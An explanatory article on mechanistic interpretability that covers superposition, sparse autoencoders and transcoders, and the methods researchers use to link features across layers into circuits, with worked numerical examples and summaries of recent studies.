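# Building neural-network circuits from features found layer by layer

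## The strategy and the terms it rests on

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs, step by internal step. Nobody writes those steps by hand. Developers design a training process, and the process adjusts millions or billions of numbers, the network's weights, until the network does its task well. The weights describe the network completely, but not in terms a person can follow, so much of the field tries to reverse-engineer networks instead. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide that work into three steps: break the network into parts, form hypotheses about what the parts do and how they interact, and test the hypotheses. (Concept-based interpretability goes the other way. There a researcher starts with a concept, say the sentiment of a sentence, and looks for the part of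 the network that corresponds to it.)

Since 2023, researchers have commonly started by breaking up the internal state of each layer into features, one layer at a time. Only then do they connect the features of different layers into circuits, which are graphs of features and causal links that together produce some behaviour. How well this explains the network depends a great deal on what counts as a feature.

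### Layers, activations and neurons

A neural network computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, transforms it and passes the result on. The list that a layer computes for one position in the input is called an activation. It is convenient to treat an activation as a vector, a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list.

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, pieces about the size of a short word, and keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds something to it. Attention layers carry information between positions, so the vector for "it" can pick up something from the noun that "it" refers to. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on each position separately. A simple MLP layer multiplies the vector by a matrix and applies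 a function such as ReLU to each resulting number. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The layer then multiplies the result by a second matrix and adds the product to the stream.

The numbers in the middle of that sequence are the activations of the layer's neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe each neuron as adding its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream, so the direction of its contribution stays the same and only the size varies.

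Although neurons therefore look like the natural parts to study, many of them are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. In a small language model studied in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. According to Sharkey and colleagues, attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, are no better as units of study. There is even less reason to treat the individual coordinates of the residual stream as meaningful units, because little in a transformer's design favours one set of axes there over another (Hänni, Mendel and Kozaronek, 2023, *Decomposing Activations into Features*).

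### Superposition

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons has been superposition. Under this hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons, or direction in activation space.

The activations of a layer with two neurons are points in a plane, which has room for five features if each is an arrow of length 1 and the arrows are 72 degrees apart. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* (2023) introduces the idea with a pentagon of this kind. The dot product of the activation with a feature's arrow gives a reading of how strongly that feature is present. If one feature is active at strength 1, its own arrow gives a reading of 1, the two neighbouring arrows give 0.31 and the two far ones give −0.81. A threshold somewhat above 0.31 removes the false readings. If two features that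 are not neighbours are both active at strength 1, their arrows add up to a vector of length 0.62 that points along the arrow between them. The feature for that middle arrow is absent but gives a reading of 0.62, while the two active features give 0.19 each.

The scheme works only if features are sparse, meaning that few are active on any one input. It works better in high dimensions, which have room for many almost perpendicular directions that interfere with each other only slightly. Astral Codex Ten describes a toy network from the AI company Anthropic that had to store 400 features in 30 neurons.

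Bricken and colleagues tried to train networks without superposition, going as far as models in which only one neuron at a time could be active. The neurons were still polysemantic, because mixing features in one neuron can give a lower loss. Suppose four features, A to D, are equally common and mutually exclusive, each predicts a different next token, and the model has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts perfectly on A and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires on both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Bricken and colleagues concluded that it was better to separate features after training, in a second network.

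Researchers now disagree about how much neurons need this treatment. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers misread the classic examples of superposition, and estimates from a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron "poles" (positive and negative activations counted separately) have one main function. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons write as well as what makes them fire, and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as the learned ones. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, replied to Cammarata that the essay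 is too generous in counting neurons as having a single meaning, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026). If the case for neurons holds up, the first half of the layer-by-layer plan gets much easier for MLP layers, since the neurons could serve as the features. However, the residual stream has no neurons, and researchers would still have to connect the layers.

### The sparse autoencoder

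The standard tool for separating features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that turns one layer's activation into a much longer list of numbers, most of which are zero. It is trained to reconstruct the original activation from that list.

It has two halves. The encoder computes a strength for each feature. If x is the activation, the strength of feature i is

fᵢ = ReLU( wᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ )

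where wᵢ is a vector of encoder weights, b is an offset common to all features and cᵢ is a bias for this one. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of directions:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Each dᵢ is the direction of one feature, and the full set of m features is the dictionary. In the cases of interest m is larger than the number of dimensions of x. Training adjusts w, b, c and d together to make the following loss small, averaged over a large collection of activations:

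loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the feature strengths multiplied by λ, which the researcher chooses. The directions dᵢ must have length 1. Otherwise, training could shrink the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by making all the strengths tiny and all the directions long.

An example with three neurons and four features shows what the two terms do. Let the directions be

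d₁ = (1, 0, 0), d₂ = (0, 0.6, 0.8), d₃ = (0, 0.8, −0.6), d₄ = (−0.8, 0, 0.6).

Let the encoder weights equal the directions, with b zero and every cᵢ equal to −0.1. The activation to rebuild is x = (2.1, 1.94, 2.42). Its dot products with the four directions are 2.1, 3.1, 0.1 and −0.228. Subtract 0.1 from each, set what is negative to zero, and the strengths come out as 2, 3, 0 and 0. Two features are active, and the decoder returns

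2 × (1, 0, 0) + 3 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (2, 1.8, 2.4).

This misses the original by (0.1, 0.14, 0.02), a squared error of 0.03. The strengths add up to 5, so with λ = 0.2 the loss is 0.03 + 1.00 = 1.03.

The first three directions could have rebuilt x exactly, with strengths 2.1, 3.1 and 0.1. At λ = 0.2, the exact version has a loss of 1.06, which is higher than the loss of the approximate version with two features, so training yields the approximate one. At λ = 0.05, the exact version has the lower loss, 0.265 against 0.28, and the third feature is active again. Whether that feature counts as present in the activation therefore depends on the λ the researcher chose. To show where an SAE falls between sparsity and exact reconstruction, researchers usually report L0, the average number of active features.

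Without the penalty, the task would have no unique answer, because a dictionary with more directions than dimensions can express the same activation in infinitely many ways. Finding the sparsest expression exactly is computationally intractable in general, and there are stronger approximate methods than the SAE. Bricken and colleagues chose not to use them, partly because of scale and partly because they worried that a strong enough method might extract features "which the model itself cannot access". An SAE has nearly the same form as an MLP layer, so it should be about as good at separating features as the network under study.

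Hänni and colleagues describe an experiment by Lee Sharkey and others that gives some evidence that the method can find features that are really present. The experimenters made up a set of directions, generated artificial activations as random sparse sums of them, and trained an SAE on the activations alone. With a good choice of dictionary size and penalty, the SAE recovered the original directions closely. Real networks have no known set of directions to compare against, and Hänni and colleagues called the results there mixed. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single measure of whether an SAE was working and found none that satisfied them.

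Their own SAEs nonetheless made the method popular. They trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion activations from a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, and studied one dictionary of 4,096 features in detail. They deliberately trained the dictionaries without using the features' effects on the model's output, so that those effects could later serve as an independent check on the features. The check is fairly direct in a one-layer model, because the MLP layer's output goes almost straight to the prediction, whereas a deep model has dozens of layers in between.

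### Decompose first, connect afterwards

*Towards Monosemanticity* already contained the two-step plan. Bricken and colleagues wrote that the first step in understanding a network is to identify the right components, and they described their decomposition as a "foothold" from which to begin unravelling circuits. A few months earlier, Hänni and colleagues had described the hope of translating a network into a readable program, whose variables would be the features. They considered finding those variables a sensible way to start. When Anthropic announced *Towards Monosemanticity*, it said that the main obstacle to interpreting large language models now looked like engineering rather than science.

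*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a January 2025 post written by Bilal Chughtai and Lucius Bushnaq at Apollo Research, criticised the practice of decomposing layers in isolation. In a reply on LessWrong, Jake Mendel (jake_mendel) described the main strategy in interpretability, at least where the goal is to understand models fully, as decomposing each activation vector individually and then trying to integrate the decompositions of different layers into circuits. Mendel wrote that the second step may require "merging found features into higher level features", tweaking features, or filtering out some that turn out to belong to the dataset.

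Mendel called this strategy a bet that the features found from each layer alone are a big step in the right direction, even if they need work afterwards. Mendel found the post suggestive, but agreed with Bushnaq that it contained no conclusive argument. Views on the bet range from confidence that good assumptions about features will mostly be enough to the belief that studying any layer alone will be misleading.

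The description fits January 2025 better than the present. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to problems more directly relevant to safety. A year later, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had historically focused mainly on decomposing models into interpretable components and describing their interactions, but that its priorities had since shifted substantially. The tools have stayed in use, though. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap still counted features learned by SAEs and transcoders (relatives of SAEs that predict an MLP layer's output from its input) among the main foundations of current interpretability methods.

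### Features of the activations and features of the model

Chughtai and Bushnaq's objection depends on a distinction that is easy to miss because the word "feature" is used in two senses. They distinguish features of the activations, which help to describe a layer's activations, from features of the model, which are the terms in which the network computes. They offer a way to make each notion precise.

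Features of the activations are judged by description length, and the best decomposition is the one that encodes a layer's activations in the fewest bits. A rough count for the 512-neuron layer shows why sparse dictionaries do well by this standard. At 16 bits per number, listing every neuron's value takes 8,192 bits for each activation. If the sender and receiver share a dictionary of 4,096 features and ten are active, identifying those ten takes about 98 bits and giving their strengths takes 160. The total is 258 bits, plus some for correcting the remaining error. The dictionary contains about two million numbers, but the sender transmits it only once, so over billions of activations it adds a negligible number of bits to each. An SAE's loss is a crude approximation of this total, in which the squared error corresponds to the corrections and the L1 penalty to the bits that identify the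 active features.

The features of the model are the ones that make the causal graph of the whole network as simple as possible. In this graph, every feature at every layer is a node, and an edge links an earlier feature to each later one it helps to compute. Different decompositions of the same network give different graphs. Some are dense tangles, while in others most nodes have few edges and the nodes for separate tasks form separate modules. The criterion is a standard for judging decompositions, not a method for finding them, since nobody can try them all. It also leaves "simple" partly undefined, because it doesn't specify how many extra nodes are acceptable in exchange for removing an edge. It does imply that the right features for layer 10 depend on what layers 11 and onwards do.

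Even this definition may be too strong. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* argues that the features a model uses in its computation need not form a dictionary for its activations. Later layers read a feature by projecting the activation onto a direction, and they can do this for five directions in a plane whether or not the points in the plane are sparse sums of five vectors. An SAE looks for variables from which the activation can be rebuilt, and being able to read variables off an activation does not guarantee this.

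There are decent reasons to expect the two kinds of feature to coincide, at least roughly. Training pushes earlier layers to produce activations that are useful to later layers, so it would be odd if the most conspicuous structure in those activations had nothing to do with the computation. One commenter on Chughtai and Bushnaq's post defended single layers as a starting point for much the same reason. The case is stronger if superposition is correct. A network that stores sparse features as directions produces activations that are sparse sums of those directions, so the shortest description of the activations should largely agree with the variables the network uses, as it did in the experiment with artificial data. But the agreement was built into that experiment, because its activations were generated from the same features the method was meant to recover.

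Bricken and colleagues were agnostic about whether models are composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. But similar features turned up in different models, which suggested to them that features have some existence beyond any one model. This is weaker evidence than it looks that models are composed of features, because models trained on similar text are exposed to the same regularities, which will leave similar traces in their activations whether or not the models use them.

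The two can differ because a layer's activations do not determine how later layers use them. Suppose we keep layers 1 to 10 of a network and replace everything after them with layers trained for another task. On any given dataset, the activations at layer 10 stay the same, and so do their shortest description and any SAE trained on them. But the model's features may be quite different, because the new layers may use quite different information from layer 10. A method that uses only layer 10's activations must give the same answer for both networks, so it can be right about both only if they happen to use the same features.

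One can also hold the network fixed and change the data. The network's variables stay the same, because they belong to the weights, but the statistics of the activations change, and so does a dictionary fitted to those statistics. Chughtai and Bushnaq report that, in practice, the features an SAE finds depend heavily on the dataset used to train it.

Their more general argument is about capacity. Real data contains far more structure than a finite network can exploit, and activations retain much of the unused structure because they are transformations of that data. A short description of the activations has to account for all of it. Sparsity does not solve this problem. In reply to a commenter on the post, they stressed that the representation a model uses need not be the one with the lowest L0, since a less sparse one may suit later computation better.

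The repairs in Mendel's comment suit different faults in a dictionary. If the dictionary has several features where the later layers use a single variable, those features can be merged into one higher-level feature. If a feature is roughly right but its direction, or the range of inputs on which it is active, differs from what later layers respond to, it needs to be adjusted using information from the computation that the original training left out. A feature that tracks some regularity in the data which no later layer uses is a dataset feature, and it can be filtered out. All three repairs start from features that the layer-by-layer step has already found. Chughtai and Bushnaq also expect the opposite failure, in which a variable matters to the model but does not stand out in the activations of any single layer. Merging and filtering cannot supply a variable that the dictionary lacks, and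 adjusting can do so only if it amounts to learning the dictionary again.

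## Linking features in different layers

Training one SAE on layer 4 of a network and another on layer 5 produces two separate lists of features. Feature 18,762 on one list has no special relation to the feature with the same number on the other, because each SAE started from its own random weights and trained only on its own layer's activations. Building a circuit requires linking features across the lists, and researchers use the word "link" for several different things.

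A link between a feature in an earlier layer and one in a later layer can mean several things. For example, the earlier feature may be active on the word "panic" and the later one on expressions of fear. The link can mean that the two are similar, because they are active on the same tokens or have similar directions. It can mean that a statistical model fitted to many inputs uses the earlier feature to predict the later one. It can be causal, meaning that switching off the earlier feature on a given input changes the later one. Or it can be a direct path from the earlier feature to the later one whose strength is the same on every input. Two features may be linked in one of these senses but not in the others.

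### Resemblance and learned maps

Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, linked features by how often they are active together. They ran 10 million tokens through GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model from OpenAI, using public SAEs with 24,576 features for each layer's residual stream. They scored all of the more than 6 billion pairs of features in adjacent layers. One score was the Pearson correlation between the two features' activation strengths. The others count tokens. Sufficiency is the share of the earlier feature's active tokens on which the later feature is also active, and necessity is the share of the later feature's active tokens on which the earlier feature is also active. Jaccard similarity is the number of tokens on which both features are active divided by the number on which at least one is.

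The scores measure different relations. If the earlier feature is active on 100 tokens, the later one on 400, and both on 98, sufficiency is 0.98 but necessity is about 0.25, so the earlier feature looks like a special case of the later one. Balcells and colleagues used high necessity to look for AND gates. For example, they found a layer-2 feature for Estonia that was almost never active unless two layer-1 features for Baltic place names were both active.

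Some features pass through many layers nearly unchanged. One chain of features related to panic runs from layer 0 to layer 5, with correlations of 0.96 or more between features in adjacent layers. But with a correlation cut-off of 0.95, more than half of the features at each layer had no counterpart in an adjacent layer, and in the later layers the share rose to 80%.

A high correlation does not show that the earlier feature produces the later one. When Balcells and colleagues switched off earlier features in a sample of pairs and measured the change in the later ones, the correlation scores were only weakly related to the causal effects. Even a real causal link may be uninteresting if the feature only passes through unchanged. The residual stream carries everything forward by default, so SAEs in adjacent layers may have found the same vector twice.

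Features can also be compared by direction, without running the model. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the dot product of two directions divided by the product of their lengths, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, match the features of two layers using only the SAEs' weights. They found that the method works best at intermediate sparsity and less well when more than 100 features are active at a time. Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, used this kind of matching to follow features through a model.

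In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) tested whether features matched by cosine similarity are causally linked. In the small language model Pythia-160M, they looked for triples in which a residual-stream feature and a feature of the next MLP layer's output together predict a target feature in the residual stream after that layer. They then removed the MLP feature and counted the effect as strong if the target changed by at least two of its standard deviations. The effect was strong in about 70% of the triples where the MLP feature and the target had a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more, so a close match in direction is decent evidence of a causal link.

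Low similarity between features in different layers is little evidence that they are not linked. In 88% of the 38,125 triples with strong effects, the target's similarity to each of its two sources was below 0.7, and in 62% it was below 0.4. The result was weaker in Gemma-3-4B, a larger model from Google, where 54% fell below 0.7, though Droste and colleagues tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked candidates in that model. It is not very surprising that similarity misses so many links, because when a layer combines two features into something new, there is no reason to expect the result to point in the same direction as either of them.

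A learned map drops the requirement of resemblance. Write f for the strengths of the earlier layer's features and g for the strengths of the later layer's. A researcher can train a matrix W to predict g from f while penalising the size of its entries:

loss = ‖g − Wf‖² + λ Σ |Wᵢⱼ|

The penalty drives most weights to zero, which leaves short formulas such as g₁ = 0.8 f₃ + 0.6 f₇. These are easy to read and the same for every input. But they only predict a feature, and the network may compute it from something else. Suppose the network produces a later feature by copying earlier feature A, and another earlier feature, B, is active on exactly the same inputs at twice the strength. A weight of 0.5 on B then predicts the later feature as well as a weight of 1 on A. The penalty is lower for the smaller weight, so training links the later feature to B, even though switching off B would not change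 that feature.

### Sparse feature circuits

Switching a feature off shows what effect it has for one input, but the model must be run again for each feature. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) replaces most of those runs with estimates. Its main test is subject-verb agreement. The model gets a pair of inputs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and a number m measures its preference between two verb forms, for example the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". The aim is to find the features responsible for the difference in m between the two inputs, and the links between those features.

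The method starts by inserting SAEs at the output of every attention layer and MLP layer, and in the residual stream after each layer. Normally an SAE's reconstruction differs from the activation, and putting it into the model would change the model's behaviour. Marks and colleagues avoid this by keeping the difference, ε:

x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ + b + ε

The right-hand side equals x exactly, so the model's output stays the same. The feature strengths are now variables in the computation, so software that calculates gradients can calculate one for each feature. Each ε also becomes a node, called an error node, which represents the part of x that the features don't reconstruct. In the 2024 version of *Sparse Feature Circuits*, the errors accounted for between 1% and 15% of the variance in the activations.

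Next comes the effect of each node. If a feature has strength a on "The teacher" and a′ on "The teachers", its indirect effect is the change in m when the model runs on "The teacher" with that one feature set to a′. The quickest estimate assumes that m changes in a straight line:

effect ≈ (∂m/∂a) × (a′ − a)

If m rises by 0.4 for each unit of the feature, and the feature goes from 0 to 3, the estimated effect on m is 1.2. Estimating effects this way is called attribution patching. It is useful because two forward passes and one backward pass give estimates for every feature in the model.

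The straight-line estimate can be far off when a feature's effect has a threshold. For example, a feature might have no effect on m until its strength passes 1, after which m rises by 1 per unit. Going from 0 to 3 then raises m by 2, but the gradient at 0 is zero, so the estimated effect is also zero. Integrated gradients takes more compute and averages the gradient over several points between the two values. Marks and colleagues use ten points, which here are 3, 2.7, 2.4 and so on down to 0.3. The gradient is 1 at seven of them and 0 at the other three, so the estimate is 0.7 × 3 = 2.1, close to the true effect of 2. They chose integrated gradients because attribution patching underestimated effects in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream.

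They then average each node's estimate over all the input pairs and keep the nodes whose effect, positive or negative, is above a threshold. Only after this do they turn to links. The estimated effect of a link from feature u to feature v is a product of three numbers:

effect of link ≈ (∂m/∂v) × (∂v/∂u) × (u′ − u)

If u rises by 3, each unit of u raises v by 0.5, and each unit of v raises m by 0.4, then the link has an effect of 3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. Links between the residual stream at one layer and the next need a correction, since part of the influence runs through attention and MLP nodes that have links of their own. Marks and colleagues subtract that part to avoid counting it twice. A second threshold removes the weak links, leaving the circuit.

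To find out how much of the behaviour a circuit C accounts for, they run the model with every node outside C held at its average value. They compare the result with the full model M and with the empty circuit ∅, in which every node sits at its average:

faithfulness = ( m(C) − m(∅) ) / ( m(M) − m(∅) )

A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the model's preference, and 0 means that it does no better than averages. On sentences held out from the search, about 100 nodes were enough for more than half of the performance in Pythia-70M, and about 500 in Gemma-2-2B. Circuits of neurons needed roughly 1,500 and 50,000 nodes to get to half. (The test leaves out the first third of the circuit, because early features tend to respond to specific words, and the held-out sentences use different ones.)

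These figures made feature circuits look far more compact than neuron circuits, but they overstate the difference, partly because a single error node is a whole vector, which can carry much more information than a single neuron. Marks and colleagues pointed this out, and when they removed the error nodes in the residual stream, the circuits' maximum faithfulness fell sharply.

The choice of neurons also affects circuit size. Earlier work had usually treated the coordinates of an MLP layer's output as its neurons, instead of the real neurons inside the layer. Arora and colleagues reran the agreement task on Llama 3.1 8B with the real neurons and got circuits about 100 times smaller than with the output coordinates. They also estimated effects with a different method, RelP, which freezes the model's nonlinear parts at the values they take on the input. The rest of the model is then linear,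 so one backward pass is enough. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness. Jafari and colleagues (2025) had found in *RelP* that the method matches integrated gradients on feature circuits without needing its ten steps. Much of the gap in size between feature circuits and neuron circuits therefore seems to have come from how the two were compared.

A feature circuit should be small, but its nodes also have to be interpretable. In the Pythia-70M experiments, human raters found SAE features considerably more interpretable than neurons (defined broadly to include output coordinates). One circuit handled sentences such as "The girl that the teacher sees has", in which the verb has to agree with "girl" and not with the nearer "teacher". Some of its features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural. Others detect where the relative clause begins and ends, and help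 carry the subject's number past it. A third group promotes the matching verb forms. Marks and colleagues had set the threshold high to keep the circuit down to 86 nodes they could label, and its faithfulness was only 0.21.

### Where gradients mislead

The thresholds inside an SAE are another source of error. Many recent SAEs are TopK SAEs, which have no L1 penalty. The encoder gives every feature a score, keeps the k highest and sets the rest to zero. The public TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M keep 16 features out of 32,768. A feature in seventeenth place has a strength of zero and a gradient of zero, however close it is to the cut-off, so gradient-based methods give no link to it. Yet a small increase in its score could put it in the top 16, and its strength would jump from zero to about the level of the cut-off.

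In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) tested five public pairs of TopK SAEs on adjacent layers and found that switching off one feature in the earlier layer changed which features were active in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. When the set of active features changed, the features that entered or left it accounted for most of the total change in strengths. Li also measured the error of the usual gradient-based prediction relative to the size of the true change, so that predicting no change would score 1. For one pair in Pythia-70M, the median error was 0.739, not much better than predicting no change.

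Li then used the same gradients to predict every feature's new score, including those below the cut-off, and picked the top 16 again. The median error dropped to 0.121. Although this method predicted the features better, it predicted the model's behaviour on subject-verb agreement less accurately. The features that entered and left the top 16 added up to a bigger change in the activation than the one that occurred in the model. Some of this turnover seems to come from the SAE's selection rule and to have no effect on the model's later layers. A causal link between two SAE features can therefore be real within the SAEs but overstate what happens in the model.

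### Why SAE links change from input to input

Even an exact measurement of one feature's effect on another holds only for the input on which it was made. Suppose a single MLP layer sits between two SAE features. The earlier feature adds its direction to the residual stream. Each neuron in the MLP layer responds to that direction by some amount, and its output vector raises or lowers the later feature. A ReLU neuron that is off passes nothing on, so the strength of the link through the MLP layer is a sum over only the active neurons, and which neurons are active depends on the input.

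Suppose two neurons connect an earlier feature to a later one. Neuron 1 rises by 1 for each unit of the earlier feature, and raises the later feature by 2 for each unit of its own activation. Neuron 2 rises by 3 per unit of the earlier feature, and lowers the later feature by 1 per unit of its own activation. If only neuron 1 is active, the link has strength 2. If both are active, the strength is 2 − 3 = −1, and if neither is, it is 0. Which case applies depends on what else in the input turns the neurons on or off. A real MLP layer has thousands of neurons, and an SAE feature is usually spread over many of them.

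Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, give an example of the limits of measuring a link on a single input. Suppose a researcher switches features off on one input and finds that a feature for Polish surnames, before the MLP layer, drives some feature after it. This doesn't show whether English surnames would also drive the later feature, or whether there are inputs on which the Polish-surname feature is active and the later feature is not. Averaging over many inputs gives a general link, but no longer shows how much the link matters on any particular input.

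### Transcoders and virtual weights

Dunefsky and colleagues and Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, got around the problem by replacing the MLP layer. Their tool, the transcoder, has the same form as an SAE, and the only change is the target. An SAE has to return the vector it received, while a transcoder receives the MLP layer's input x and has to return the layer's output. If T(x) is the vector it returns, the loss becomes

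loss = ‖MLP(x) − T(x)‖² + λ (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

Each feature now has an input direction (the encoder weights that determine when it is active) and an output direction d, which it adds to the residual stream. Replacing every MLP layer with its transcoder gives a "replacement model."

In that model the links are simple. Suppose an earlier feature has the output direction (1, 0, 2) and a feature in a later layer has the input direction (0.5, 1, 1). Their dot product is

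1 × 0.5 + 0 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 2.5.

This number, 2.5, is the virtual weight between the two features. It depends only on the transcoders' weights, so it is the same for every input. If the earlier feature has a strength of 2 on one input, it contributes 2 × 2.5 = 5 to the later feature, and if its strength is 0.4 on another, it contributes 1. Dunefsky and colleagues describe this as splitting the link into a part that depends on the input (the strength) and a part that does not (the weight).

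A contribution of 5 doesn't guarantee that the later feature is active, because the ReLU acts on the total. If other features contribute −6 and the bias is zero, the total is −1 and the feature stays off. But one can still see which features kept it off. According to Ge and colleagues, the benefit is that when a feature's main source is active on a new input, the feature should be active again unless something with a negative weight is also active.

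A transcoder has at least as many nonlinear steps as an MLP layer, but each of its ReLUs belongs to a feature. The nonlinear steps are therefore inside the circuit's nodes, and the links between nodes are linear. With SAEs, the nonlinear steps sit between two features, in neurons that are not part of the circuit.

Two parts of the transformer still depend on the input. Attention layers use fixed matrices to transform the information they move between positions, but the amount they move depends on attention scores computed from the text. Layers also rescale the residual stream by an input-dependent factor before they use it. The usual solution is to run the original model on a prompt and treat the resulting attention scores and scaling factors as constants. This gives the direct links for that prompt, but it does not explain why the model attended where it did.

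Ge and colleagues partly explain why a model attends from one token to another by splitting the attention score into contributions from pairs of features. In a sentence that contains "WebM" and later "Web", GPT-2 small predicts "M" by attending from the second "Web" to the earlier "M". The score comes largely from pairing a feature for "Web" at the second "Web" with a feature for "the previous token was Web" at the "M".

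An attribution graph links features in different layers. Its nodes are the features active on one prompt, and its links are their linear effects on each other. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) builds one in a typical way. It adds an error term to each transcoder to make up for what the transcoder gets wrong on the prompt, keeps the 4,096 features with the most influence on the output, and then trims the graph to the smallest part that retains 80% of the node influence and 95% of the link influence. Researchers can also build this kind of graph from cross-layer transcoders, whose features write to several layers.

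Because virtual weights are fixed, researchers can study a feature without any text. Dunefsky and colleagues took the dot product of a first-layer feature's input direction with the embedding of every token in GPT-2's vocabulary. For one feature, the highest-scoring tokens included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that it responds to Polish and similar surnames. In blind tests, they also tried to work out what a feature in the ninth of the model's 12 layers did without reading any text that activated it. In one test, they followed the weights back to features for semicolons, surnames, years and an opening bracket, and guessed that the feature responds to semicolons inside citations such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". They then looked at the text that activated the feature and found that they were right.

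A large virtual weight can still be irrelevant in practice, because the two features it connects may never be active on the same input. *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes interference from context-dependent parts of the model as a major limitation of weight-based analysis. It also notes that correcting the weights by how often features are active together makes them depend on a dataset again.

### The greater-than circuit

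The main case study in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* re-examined a behaviour of GPT-2 small that Hanna and others had already traced. Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", the model tends to continue with a two-digit number greater than 37. The earlier study had found that MLP layer 10 contributes heavily to this behaviour and had examined the layer's neurons.

Dunefsky and colleagues trained a transcoder for layer 10 and ran all 100 prompts with starting years from 1700 to 1799. Their circuit agreed with the earlier one. An attention head in layer 9 brings information about the starting year to the last position, where it activates features in layer 10. With the transcoder, they could also describe those features. The most important ones were each active for starting years in a certain range and raised the probability of years after that range.

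They also compared features with neurons by keeping only the k features or neurons whose activity varied most across the prompts. Up to k = 23 the features did better, and a handful of them recovered most of the model's performance. The score dropped sharply when the 24th feature was added, because it raised all two-digit years by about the same amount, which doesn't help separate the right years from the wrong ones. Without that feature, the features still did better than the neurons, although they never quite reached the original model's performance. The study covers one layer of a small model from 2019 on one narrow task, and ranking by variation is a crude way to select neurons. At the time it was good evidence that transcoder features could give a shorter account of an MLP layer than its neurons did.

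### Modelling a computation

An SAE models what a layer represents, so a causal link between SAE features still runs through the original MLP layer. Even if the features are badly chosen, the measurement reflects what the layer does on that input. A transcoder models how the layer turns its input into its output, and it can produce the right output through a different computation. A virtual weight is part of the replacement model, so it describes the original model only if the transcoder computes the output in the same way as the original layer.

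The learned map had a similar weakness. Suppose an MLP layer responds to feature A, and in the training data feature B is always active at the same strength as A. A transcoder that responds to B instead gives the right output on every training example. The mistake shows up only if somebody changes A without changing B, or compares the transcoder's derivatives with the layer's. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) warns of shortcuts like this and describes a remedy called Jacobian matching. It adds a penalty to the training loss when the transcoder's Jacobian, the table of derivatives of each output with respect to each input, differs from the original layer's. Researchers call agreement in the intermediate steps as well as the outputs mechanistic faithfulness.

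A transcoder outperforms an SAE when the layer works the way the transcoder assumes. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) introduces a transformer whose MLP output is by construction a sparse sum of known vectors, so the directions each method finds can be checked against the true ones. A transcoder trained on one of its layers had 3.8 times less error than an SAE trained on the layer's output, and its directions had a 52.6% higher average cosine similarity to the true ones.

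In ordinary models, transcoder features also seem easier to understand. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, had a language model write explanations of features, then tested whether the explanations could predict which texts activate them. In Pythia-160M, with 32 features active at a time, the predictions were right 78.7% of the time for a transcoder and 70.2% for an SAE. However, inserting the transcoder into the model made the model's own predictions slightly worse than inserting the SAE did. The skip transcoder, a variant with an extra linear path from input to output, did better than both on both measures. These results don't test whether the MLP layer uses these features, since a feature can be easy to explain because it follows some obvious pattern in the text.

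*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compared the Jacobians of transcoders with those of the layers they replace, on a scale where 1 means the same pattern of derivatives and 0 means no relation. In Gemma 3 4B, the score was only about 0.3. Nearly all of it came from features that had each copied a single neuron, with input and output directions close to that neuron's. Those features alone scored as well as the whole transcoder, and the rest scored about 0.05.

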